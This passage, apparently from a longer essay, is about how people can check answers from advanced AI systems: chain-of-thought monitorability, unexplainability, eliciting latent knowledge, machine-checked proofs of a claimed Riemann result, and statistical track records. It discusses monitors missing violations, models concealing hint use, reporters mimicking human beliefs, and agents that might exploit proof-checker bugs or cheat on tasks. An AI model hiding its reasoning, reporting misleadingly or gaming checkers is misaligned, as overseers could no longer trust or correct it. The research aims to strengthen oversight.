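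Models' written reasoning may continue to become less useful for monitoring them. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models can reason more without writing as they get better at predicting text, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give them more control over what they write when they reason. The paper calls these two abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) described how the foundations of oversight were likely to weaken. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties it tracks were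 weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

The hint experiments show a similar change at OpenAI, though not everywhere. In Redwood's tests, GPT-5 mentioned hints fairly often, while the GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more than most models did and rarely mentioned them. The models with public weights mentioned hints the most. For the newest Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models, Redwood could read only a summary of the reasoning, which may have left out some mentions. Ordinary users of those systems may also have to judge an answer by a summary of the reasoning behind it.

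Reading a model's full reasoning doesn't always help a monitor catch violations. Exame describes a simulated security test in which GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw only a record of actions, and 51 per cent when it could also read the full reasoning. Plausible reasoning may have made bad actions look acceptable. OpenAI published neither the number of cases nor an explanation, so the test is weak evidence about monitoring in general.

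Written reasoning is still worth reading when the question is hard. A proof that would take a mathematician weeks is far beyond what Astra can do without writing, so a model working on one has to write down intermediate results that people can examine. But the text may leave out shorter pieces of reasoning, possibly including why the model chose one approach over another.

### Yampolskiy's case that some explanations must fail

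Better tools might recover much more of what happens inside a model. But Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that, for some decisions of a superintelligent system, no explanation can be both 100 per cent accurate and comprehensible to people.

In his example, a network weighs 100 facts about a mortgage applicant and approves or rejects the loan. A list of all 100 facts and the network's weights would be accurate but useless to the applicant. If the bank named only the two most important facts, she would understand the explanation, but it would be inaccurate, because the other 98 facts also contributed and could have changed the decision.

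Some decisions, however, have a short, accurate explanation even when the whole network doesn't. Suppose approval requires 50 points, the applicant's income and savings give her 70, and the other 98 facts can subtract at most 15. Then her income, her savings and that limit fully account for the approval. If her income and savings gave her only 60 points, the other facts could change the result, so this explanation would fail. Such a limit may also be hard to prove for a real network.

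Yampolskiy supports the general claim with an argument about data compression. Suppose we write a decision, together with the model and data behind it, as a string of *N* binary digits. There are 2^*N* strings of that length but only 2^*N* − 1 shorter ones, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. This is true, but an explanation of one decision has to include only what bears on that decision, as with the applicant who has 70 points.

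He considers letting a system make only decisions it can explain, but objects that it would then sometimes pass up the best decision. That is a real drawback, but people may be willing to accept it. For example, a town might well prefer a slightly more expensive bridge if its engineers can follow the design.

Yampolskiy also compares people with simple kinds of computer. A finite automaton, which has a fixed number of internal states, can't always tell whether a sequence of brackets is correctly matched, because the brackets may be nested more deeply than it can count. A machine with unlimited memory doesn't have this limit. Yampolskiy suggests that people will similarly fail to understand some explanations from a superintelligence.

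The analogy doesn't show that useful partial explanations are impossible. An automaton with 12 states, one for each depth from 0 to 10 and one for failure, can correctly classify every sequence nested up to ten deep. It can also reject any sequence that begins with a closing bracket, however long. The theorem shows only that no single automaton can handle all of the infinitely many cases, whereas a person who asks an oracle a question needs to understand one finite explanation. People can also extend their memory with paper. Yampolskiy accepts that they could understand these explanations in theory, given infinite time, so his claim is about what is practical.

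Yampolskiy's last argument uses Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent system of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. He argues that if decisions correspond to mathematical statements and explanations to proofs, then some decisions have no explanation. He concedes that this mapping need not preserve what the decisions are about. But a record of a finite computation already proves that the program produced its output, though the record may be far too long to read. It may be impossible to prove that the output was the right decision, but in that case the machine has no proof to share either.

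These arguments don't fully support his conclusion that a non-trivial explanation can't be both accurate and understandable. He himself says that a chess program could justify sacrificing its queen by showing that the move forces checkmate, and if the checkmate is two moves away, a beginner can follow every line. The arguments do give a strong reason to expect that some decisions will be beyond any explanation people can use. He also warns that people who accept an oracle's answers without explanation couldn't tell if it began to give wrong or manipulative ones. The warning holds for a forecast about a dam, but people could detect wrong answers that they can check separately, such as the factors of a number.

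### Eliciting latent knowledge

A system might also have an accurate explanation that people could understand but give them a different one. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, made this problem precise in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. Latent knowledge is information that is in the system but not in its answers.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery too complicated for the owners to operate. The system's predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. One sequence lets a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor correctly forecasts an image of a diamond, which is all the owners see. To make that forecast, it may have computed that the thief would leave the picture there,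 in which case its internal numbers contain the information that the diamond is gone.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes training a reporter, a second network that reads the predictor's internal numbers and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" The reporter is trained on cases where humans are confident of the answer. This training could produce a "direct translator", which would find what the predictor represents about the diamond and put it into words, or a "human simulator", which would answer with what a person watching the camera would believe.

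| Case | Camera image | Owners' label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clumsy theft | Empty stand | No | No | No |
| Theft with a picture | Diamond | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |

Both reporters are right in every case that the owners can label correctly, so training on those cases doesn't favour the translator. If the training data includes a theft hidden by a picture, the owners will mislabel it and training will penalise the translator for being right. Similarly, if developers rewarded a medical oracle for answers that doctors approved of, it may have learned to predict what doctors would approve of.

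Christiano, Cotra and Xu work through the problem as a contest. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker looks for a situation where that training would still produce the human simulator.

The builder might favour simple reporters, hoping that translating is simpler than simulating a person. The breaker replies that the predictor may represent the vault in terms that don't map simply onto ours, for instance as a huge collection of atoms. The translator would then need a long definition of "diamond", so the simulator might be simpler. Favouring fast reporters has a similar problem, because searching a very detailed representation for the diamond could take longer than imitating someone who glances at a screen.

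Another proposal is to penalise a reporter for relying on the parts of the predictor that represent the camera image, since a simulator needs information about what people will see. But a simulator could compute the image from the earlier parts that represent the thief and the picture.

The builder could also improve the labels by giving the owners AI assistants to help them investigate. If the assistants discover the picture, the owners can label that case correctly, and the simulator would have to imitate better-informed people. The breaker answers that training may give the predictor new ways of understanding the world faster than the assistants can explain them. The owners would then miss other thefts even with the assistants' help.

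The three researchers wanted a method that would work in the worst case, so they rejected any method that could plausibly fail, even if it might work on most real systems. In early 2022 the center offered prizes for new proposals. It received 197 and awarded $274,000, but none of the proposals solved the problem.

Experiments have since tested some related ideas on language models. Burns and colleagues, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), looked for truth without using any human labels. They took pairs of opposite statements, such as "the diamond is in the vault" and "the diamond is not in the vault", and trained a probe, a simple formula that turns a model's internal numbers into a probability. If the probe gives the two statements the probabilities *p* and *q*, its penalty is

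(*p* + *q* − 1)² + (the smaller of *p* and *q*)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposites. The second prevents the probe from answering one half to everything. The penalty is 0.01 when *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.1, and 0.25 when both are 0.5. Across six models, the probe was about 4 percentage points more accurate on average than asking the model, and it stayed accurate when the researchers' prompts led the model to answer wrongly.

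But other things besides truth fit this formula. An owner who trusts the camera also gives the two statements probabilities that add up to 1, so a probe that had found the owner's opinion would pass just as well. Farquhar and colleagues showed in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that this is a problem in practice. When they added one of two irrelevant words to each example, the method often learned to tell the words apart instead of finding the correct answer. When they added the opinion of a fictional character, it often found that opinion instead.

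Mallen and colleagues had better results with labelled examples in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). They trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a prompt, then trained probes on prompts where the models answered truthfully. They scored each method by how often it ranked a true statement above a false one. On prompts with "Bob", the best probe recovered 89 per cent of the gap between the model's truthful and untruthful scores. For example, if a model scored 0.95 when it was truthful and 0.45 with "Bob" in the prompt, the probe would score about 0.9 on the "Bob" prompts. It recovered 75 per cent on questions harder than those it was trained on.

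An oracle's users need a probe that learns from cases people can label and then works on cases they can't. The harder questions test this on a small scale, but Mallen and colleagues had themselves trained the errors into the models and knew the right answer to every question. If engineers trained a probe on dams they already understood, it might have learned to detect danger, or only what engineers believe to be dangerous. They could tell which it had learned only by finding a dam they were wrong about.

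## Checking an answer with a machine-checked proof

Mathematicians and programmers checked Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis by running it through several proof checkers. A checker works only on the finished proof, so it doesn't matter whether anyone can interpret the network that wrote it or believe the network's account of its own reasoning.

### How a proof checker works

Leonardo de Moura (2025), who started the Lean project in 2013, introduces the language with the definition of an odd number, a theorem, a proof and an incorrect proof. A similar, very small example is the theorem that 5 is odd. A whole number *n* is odd if *n* = 2*k* + 1 for some whole number *k*. The proof that 5 is odd consists of the value *k* = 2 and the calculation 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The kernel, the small part of Lean that checks proofs, repeats the calculation and accepts the proof. If someone supplies *k* =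 3 instead, the kernel gets 7 and rejects the proof.

A proof can also cover infinitely many cases at once. To prove that the sum of any two odd numbers *m* and *n* is even, we can argue as follows:

1. Since *m* is odd, *m* = 2*a* + 1 for some whole number *a*.
2. Since *n* is odd, *n* = 2*b* + 1 for some whole number *b*.
3. So *m* + *n* = (2*a* + 1) + (2*b* + 1).
4. By the laws of arithmetic, the right-hand side equals 2(*a* + *b* + 1).
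5. So *m* + *n* is twice a whole number, which is what "even" means.

The kernel checks that the definition of "odd" supplies *a* and *b*, that step 3 only replaces equals with equals, that step 4 uses laws of arithmetic it has already accepted, and that the last line fits the definition of "even". Because *a* and *b* can be any whole numbers, these five steps cover every pair of odd numbers.

Students sometimes use the same letter for both numbers and write *m* = 2*a* + 1 and *n* = 2*a* + 1. The sum is then 2(2*a* + 1), which is even. This argument covers only the case where *m* and *n* are equal, but a hurried reader might not object because the algebra is right and the conclusion is true. The kernel rejects it because the definition of "odd" doesn't require both numbers to have the same *a*.

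Lean does this by treating a statement as a type of data and a proof as an item of that type. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. When the function is used, the kernel checks that its input is a proof of A, much as other programming languages don't allow a number to be multiplied by a word. People seldom write out every step. They write short commands such as "simplify this", which other parts of Lean expand into full proofs. Mistakes in those parts pose little risk because the kernel checks whatever they produce.

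For the same reason, people don't have to trust whoever wrote a proof. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a project to write the prime number theorem in Lean, where software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend volunteered to prove small pieces. They worked from a "blueprint", a map of all the statements in the proof and how they depend on each other. The organisers could accept a piece from a stranger without checking whether the stranger was good at mathematics. They could also accept one from a dishonest oracle. The oracle could refuse to provide a proof, but it couldn't get a theorem past a sound kernel without a valid one.

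### The four-colour theorem

Long before 2026, mathematicians had argued about proofs that nobody can read. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions with a common border have different colours. They supposed that some maps need five colours, and showed that the smallest such map would have to contain at least one of almost 2,000 particular arrangements of regions. A computer then showed that the smallest such map can't contain any of these arrangements, because in each case people could shrink the map, colour the smaller map with four colours, and use that colouring to colour the original with four. Therefore no map needs five colours.

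The computer's part took more than a thousand hours, and no person could go through it all. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko accepted the theorem but denied that it had a proof in the traditional sense, because mathematicians could not survey the whole argument. He thought their belief in it rested partly on the experiment of running a machine and seeing what it printed. He imagined Martian mathematicians who learn to accept theorems from a genius called Simon. Simon's proofs become too long for anyone else to check, and the Martians eventually accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko argued that "by computer" appeals to authority in the same way, though people have better evidence that computers are reliable.

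Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need to survey a proof to recognise it as one, but that being surveyable is not part of what makes it a proof. On his view, computers gave mathematicians a new way to check proofs but did not change the idea of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued that experience had always played a part in proof. Someone who adds up a long column of figures relies on evidence that their memory and handwriting are good enough, just as a computer's user relies on evidence that the computer is reliable.

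These replies seem right to me, but they don't help someone who doubts a particular program. Appel and Haken had written their program specially for this problem, and they had also checked hundreds of pages of diagrams by hand. Georges Gonthier dealt with both difficulties in a formal version of the proof, completed in 2005 and described in *Formal Proof—The Four-Color Theorem* (2008). He used Coq, another proof checker, and a later form of the argument with only 633 arrangements. Coq checked both the reasoning that people had done by hand and a proof that the program for testing arrangements does what it should.

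Nobody has yet surveyed all the cases, but a doubter can now examine a small kernel that people also use to check thousands of other theorems, instead of software that Appel and Haken used once. In Tymoczko's story, this would be like making Simon write out every step for an endlessly patient clerk who knows only the rules of logic.

### How Alpöge and Claude found the Riemann proof

Alpöge announced the Riemann proof in a four-page note. The blogger thezvi quotes it at length and reports that its timeline runs from an OpenAI announcement on October 6, 2026, to November 16. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that the discovery came late on November 15, and that Alpöge then asked Anthropic's chief executive whether he could announce it, because the company was about to go public.

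The proof is derived from an argument by Sergei Stepanov about a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Proving this simpler version means showing that an equation doesn't have too many solutions. Stepanov built a polynomial that has a zero at every solution, with each zero counting many times. For example, (*x* − 2)³ has a zero at 2 that counts three times. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if every solution is a zero that counts 20 times, there are at most 50 solutions.

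Doing the same with whole numbers is hard because mathematicians detect a polynomial's repeated zeros by differentiating, and nobody can usefully differentiate a whole number such as 7. For example, (*x* − 2)² and its derivative, 2(*x* − 2), are both zero at *x* = 2, which shows that the zero repeats. Alpöge's note describes what is missing for whole numbers as "something like differentiating whole numbers".

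Alpöge saw how two ideas worked together in a toy version of the problem and steered the work towards a similar situation in the real one. He and Claude then looked at chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift would play the role of one repeat of a zero. For a weighted count of the primes and their powers up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of √*X* lifts, or a thousand when *X* is a million. Alpöge picked out this suggestion as the one that would astonish other mathematicians.

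After that, Claude made most of the technical advances, some of which went beyond what Alpöge knew. He acknowledged having only a limited command of some of the mathematics, particularly higher-rank automorphic forms, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). These forms are the kind of symmetric functions that theta lifts act on.

He published no conventional paper, and many news reports repeated his remark that the argument ran to over 250,000 pages. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he later called this figure a joke and apologised for the confusion. He also admitted that the Lean code "is full of garbage obviously, but compiles". In an ordinary paper, that would be a good reason to doubt the result, but useless material in a formal proof can't make a false theorem pass. It only makes the argument longer and harder to understand.

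Understanding AI reports that mathematicians are still working through a rival proof, a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. The draft is a tiny fraction of the length of Alpöge's code, but it is in ordinary mathematical prose, so experts have to judge each step themselves instead of relying on a machine check.

### What the checks established

On November 21, 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that Alpöge's proof is correct in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The statement follows four criteria from *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which Kevin Buzzard had posted on his blog, Xena, eight days before Alpöge's release. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, logs in detail the checks from the first day.

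| Check | What could otherwise go wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile the code | Files are missing or contain errors | All 175,187 files compiled |
| List the axioms | The proof assumes what it should prove | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Compare the copy of Mathlib with the official one | Someone has altered a definition | 8,322 files identical, byte for byte |
| Compare the theorem with Mathlib's statement | The proof is of something else | Exact match, according to two separate tools |
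| Run other kernels on the proof | A bug in one kernel hides a mistake | Several separate kernels accepted it |

Compiling so much code takes an unusually powerful computer. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had used Claude to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, with 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines. Mathematicians had understood a proof of that theorem since the 1990s, so Claude was translating and filling in known mathematics. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the code, his own machine quickly ran out of memory, and he would not vouch for anything until the company lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Dozens of people reported compiling the Riemann proof and getting the same file of raw proof steps.

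The list of axioms matters because Lean lets users add their own. Someone could declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line, and the kernel would rightly accept that the conclusion follows. Sutherland's log shows that Alpöge's theorem uses only the three axioms that most mathematics in Lean relies on. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. Another lets a proof pick an item from any collection that isn't empty. The third lets mathematicians treat equivalent things as the same, such as the fractions 1/2 and 2/4.

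To compare the statements, volunteers wrote a separate file that contains the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib states it and uses nothing from Alpöge's code. This guards against the possibility that a definition somewhere in the 17 million lines gives a familiar name a new meaning. On the day of the release, IBTimes UK listed whether the code matched the real hypothesis as an open question. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities settled it using two tools, which confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly Mathlib's statement. That statement now explicitly excludes *s* = 1, so it no longer depends on the junk value that worried Loeffler's readers.

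Lean code can run other programs while it compiles. AI-written code could in theory delete Buzzard's files, so he uses an isolated environment for it. Such code could also interfere with the checking, so the volunteers exported the proof as plain data, which can't run anything, and gave the file of about 62 gigabytes to the kernels. A kernel called nanoda, written in Rust, accepted it in just under 28 minutes. The checker con-leche took 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads.

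No checker reported a false step, but some runs ended without a verdict. A kernel called lean4lean reached its time limit on five of the 175,187 files and accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of con-leche and another checker, con-ron, gave no verdict because they couldn't handle one kind of definition in the proof. The joint statement lists con-leche, con-ron and Lean's official kernel among those that checked the exported proof.

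Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so an AI system from the company that produced the proof also helped to verify it. Having to trust that system's report would be a serious weakness, but Sutherland published the files, logs and commands, so anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the main checks. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated them and found no errors.

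Alpöge and Claude's code proves the Riemann hypothesis and the same statement for a wider family of functions, called Dirichlet L-functions. Sutherland's log shows that con-leche accepted the wider theorem too, though the joint statement certifies only the original hypothesis. The check does not settle whether Alpöge receives the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million prize, which requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance among mathematicians. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

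### Long and short proofs

A search that humans can't follow can still produce a proof they can read. Mathematicians could read OpenAI's 49-page proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis themselves, but they had to rely on proof checkers alone for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

The length of an ordinary proof is hard to estimate from the length of a formal one. The ratio of formal to ordinary length is called the de Bruijn factor, and Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, says it is probably very large in some fields. At 40 lines a page, Alpöge's code would fill more than 400,000 pages. An ordinary version a hundred times shorter would still take over 4,000 pages, though Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify the argument itself.

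### What people still have to trust

The formal statement is usually the weakest point of a machine-checked proof. The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually good case because experts had written and vetted its statement before anyone had a proof. In other cases, the code may not match the paper. OpenAI released hundreds of results in October 2026, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for around 38 of those didn't state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, but someone who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the conjecture.

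Some statements are also very long. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable evidence because most mistakes in the list of groups would make the theorem false and so impossible to prove, but it wouldn't reveal a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove.

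People also have to trust the kernel. A soundness bug is a mistake that lets a kernel accept a proof of something false, and a single false statement can be enough to prove everything else. Suppose a kernel accepted 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by the real part of *s* minus ½ would show that every number *s* has real part ½. The Riemann hypothesis would follow immediately, and a similar argument would prove its negation.

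Lean had a bug of this kind in 2026, number 14576, and de Moura published a postmortem on August 1. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean and created con-leche, describes a short spike of bugs in Lean's kernel and in other checkers as AI models became very good at finding them. His *Riemann con leche* (2026) recounts that people worried an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of finding a proof. He had never seen an agent do this unless someone had asked it to. Still, many agents cheat on programming tasks when they can, so it would be unwise to assume they won't exploit a bug in a checker.

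Lean's developers responded by making it easier to use several checkers. A public collection now includes 36 of them, and the developers simplified Lean's logic so that new ones are easier to write. The Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops the language, is adding safeguards to the kernel and working with AI teams that have access to next-generation models. It also plans to let users compile a project without the official kernel and then check it with whichever kernel they prefer, which should remind them that compiling and checking are different.

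Several kernels are much safer than one if their mistakes are unrelated. If each of four kernels independently had a 1 in 100 chance of missing a particular false step, all four would miss it once in 100 million times. But programmers may misread the same rule in the same way. Even kernels that followed Lean's rules perfectly would accept false theorems if the rules themselves led to a contradiction. Understanding AI leaves out this possibility when it suggests that Alpöge's proof could be wrong only if all the checkers have unnoticed bugs at once.

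Two proof checkers, con-ron and Breitner's con-leche, address this worry. Each comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. Nearly all mathematicians accept that assumption, but by a theorem of Gödel's, set theory can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Somebody also has to check these formal proofs, and if they use only Lean's kernel, a bug in it could let a mistake through. People eventually have to trust something without checking it further, but it is much smaller and better tested than an AI model.

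Some people doubt that these defences are enough. The online post *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* offers a bet that within a year somebody will publish an AI-generated Lean proof that looks sound but is flawed. The proof would have to pass Comparator, one of the tools that confirmed the match for the Riemann proof, and experienced Lean programmers would have to take at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in the statement, which Comparator wouldn't catch.

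Finally, the hardware has to work. A faulty memory chip could turn a rejection into an acceptance, but different machines are very unlikely to make the same error. Sutherland also published a fingerprint of each large file, a short code that would almost certainly change if one digit of the file changed. Two people can compare fingerprints to confirm they are checking the same proof.

### Why proofs don't settle questions about medicine or the economy

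Machine-checked proof works in mathematics because mathematicians agree on what they may assume. A proof shows that the conclusion is true if the premises are, and in mathematics the premises are axioms and definitions that people chose. The method also works for software, since a program is defined as exactly as an equation. Hindustan Times notes that Microsoft originally developed Lean to verify that programs work as intended. But a proof that an insulin pump's software responds correctly to its sensor doesn't show that the sensor is accurate.

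Suppose a doctor asks an oracle how much of a drug to give a patient. The oracle recommends 100 milligrams every six hours and supplies a formal proof that the amount in the patient's body will never exceed 200 milligrams. The proof assumes that the body clears half of the drug every six hours. The amount just after each dose is then 100, 150, 175 and so on, which approaches 200 without reaching it, so every kernel would accept the proof.

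If this patient's kidneys are weak and take twelve hours to clear half of the drug, about 71 per cent is left when the next dose arrives. The amounts after the first four doses are roughly 100, 171, 221 and 256, and they keep rising towards 341 with further doses. If anything above 250 is toxic, the fourth dose poisons the patient. The proof contains no mistake, but one of its premises is false for this patient, which a proof checker cannot detect.

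Forecasts and economic plans have the same problem, usually with many more premises. In the earlier bank example, publishing a forecast of *p* made the chance of a run 0.1 + 0.8*p*, and Lean could verify that 0.5 is the only forecast that stays correct. But the 0.8 was an assumption about how strongly depositors react. If the true figure were 0.4, the correct forecast would be about 0.17. And if a plan for the economy depends on ten independent premises, each 95 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all are true is only about 60 per cent, even if the reasoning from them is rigorous.

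A formal proof can still be useful in these fields because it separates the reasoning from the premises. The doctor no longer has to check the oracle's calculation and can use a few blood samples to check how quickly this patient clears the drug.

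## Checking an answer by tests and track record

Blood samples test one premise about one patient. The doctor could also test the oracle itself by giving it the records of past patients and comparing its doses with the ones that worked. If it does well often enough, she may have good reason to trust its next recommendation without following how it got there, just as most people trust a thermometer because of its track record.

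### When an opaque process can justify a belief

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) argues that people can be justified in believing the result of a computation even if nobody can go through its steps. It starts from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to an espresso machine. One good cup might be luck, but if the machine is reliable, the next cup will probably be good too, whether or not the drinker knows what happens inside.

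Durán and Formanek call their version computational reliabilism. A person is justified in believing the result of a computer simulation if the simulation is a reliable process. In Goldman's theory the process only has to be reliable, and the believer needs no evidence that it is. Durán and Formanek also expect researchers who call a method reliable to give reasons, which can come from four sources:

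- Researchers can verify that the program solves its equations correctly, and validate the results against measurements.
- They can build several different models and see whether the same result appears in all of them.
- They can look at how often the techniques in the program have succeeded or failed before.
- Experts can judge the assumptions and say what range a believable result should fall in.

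Durán and Formanek consider expert judgement a weak source for most simulations, though climate scientists have to rely on it because they have little data for validation. Durán and Formanek offer no way to measure how much each source adds, and each source needs support of its own. For example, a simulation that depends on random numbers is worthless if the program that generates them is faulty. Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain of support ends.

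Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and argues that accuracy on past cases isn't enough. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 ID photographs to separate people who were wanted or convicted from people with no convictions. It was right about 95 per cent of the time. When they shuffled the labels and trained it again, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so the network had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. But crime depends on laws and circumstances, and no accepted theory connects it to the distance between someone's eyes. Durán concludes that the score doesn't justify believing that a particular stranger is a criminal.

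Even a perfect track record can't show whether a model has the right internal structure. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) considers two models that have identical records because their outputs always match the world, although only one has the right structure. The difference matters to a scientist who wants an explanation, but a user who only wants correct answers could rely on either.

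Some philosophers doubt that evidence from outside a system is enough to establish its reliability. In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) questions whether reliable sources make the results reliable, and whether people can judge a machine's reliability without considering its internal features.

### How many clean trials it takes

If an oracle's true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance that it answers *n* test questions without a mistake is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a failure rate of 1 per cent and 300 questions, this is 0.99^300, or about 0.049. Because this is below 0.05, 300 trials without a mistake support the claim, by the usual 95 per cent standard, that the failure rate is below 1 per cent.

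For other numbers of trials *n*, we can set (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*. When *p* is small, the answer is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, because surgeons may assume that an operation with no recorded complications is safe. If 60 patients have had the operation without complications, the true rate could still be as high as 5 per cent.

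| Clean trials | Failure rate they support |
|---|---|
| 30 | Below 10 per cent |
| 300 | Below 1 per cent |
| 3,000 | Below 0.1 per cent |
| 3,000,000 | Below one in a million |

Three million trials would take more than five and a half years at one a minute, day and night, and somebody would need to know the right answer to every question. If one of *n* trials fails, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, so a user would need around 470 trials to support a claim that the rate is below 1 per cent. The acceptable error rate depends on what people plan to do with the answer.

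### A physics test and its answer key

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics for *TheoPhysEval*. An expert in the right area could solve a typical problem in about a day or less. In one, the solver starts from a published calculation about black strings, which are relatives of black holes, in five-dimensional spacetime and must find the corresponding result in four dimensions. The researchers turned formulas into numbers wherever they could, so that a program could grade the answers and nobody could easily guess them.

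GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems when it could search the web, for under $3 each on average. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. None of the five systems solved the problem that Astra missed, which was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. The intended solution relies on a loose reading of the question.

One failure in 50 suggests an error rate of 2 per cent, but the usual 95 per cent interval extends to about 11 per cent. (The one-sided limit behind the 3/*n* rule is 9 per cent.) If a physicist gives Astra ten new calculations, the chance that it gets them all right is 82 per cent at an error rate of 2 per cent, but only 31 per cent at 11 per cent.

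Even that range is valid only if the 50 problems are a random sample of the ones physicists ask. The organisers recruited partly from people they knew, and checkable calculations are easier to find in some fields than in others. Every problem also had a definite answer. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists spend much of their time finding a good question and turning it into a calculation, which the test doesn't measure.

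At first, Astra seemed to have failed several more problems. When Chandra and colleagues consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the human solutions, and in each case Astra's answer matched the corrected solution.

An answer key may itself be wrong. Suppose a key contains four mistakes in 100 questions. An oracle that is always right will score 96, and so will a worse oracle that makes the same four mistakes as the key and four others. Graders who recheck every disagreement will correct the first oracle's score to 100. They will leave the second's at 96, although only 92 of its answers are right, because they have no reason to recheck answers that match the key.

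When answers are hard to guess, the model and the answer key should rarely contain the same mistake, but it can happen. Some of the specialists had used AI tools on their own solutions, and a person and a model can both copy an error from the same paper. A key with one undetected mistake in a thousand is also too inaccurate to show that a system's error rate is below one in a million. Once a system is better than the people who write the key, the key is mainly useful for finding disagreements, and someone then has to work out which answer is right.

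### Right once and right every time

Chandra and colleagues ran their full test only once for each system, with and without web search, so they can't say whether Astra would solve the same 49 problems again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. One question shows some coffee mugs and asks how many have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

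The best five of 18 models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try, and given several tries they could solve every group of questions. When they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and close variants, their average fell to 85.8 per cent. These questions are harder for models than ordinary easy ones, because Kelly and colleagues built them from examples that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that models made significant progress over the previous six months.

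An oracle's score from one try at each question doesn't show whether asking again would help. Suppose two oracles are each right 90 per cent of the time. The first has a 10 per cent chance of answering any question wrongly, independently each time. If a user asks it the same question three times and takes the majority answer, she will be right 97 per cent of the time. The second always answers nine questions in ten correctly and always gives the same wrong answer to the tenth. If she asks it three times, she will still be right only 90 per cent of the time, and the repetition may make her more confident in the wrong answers.

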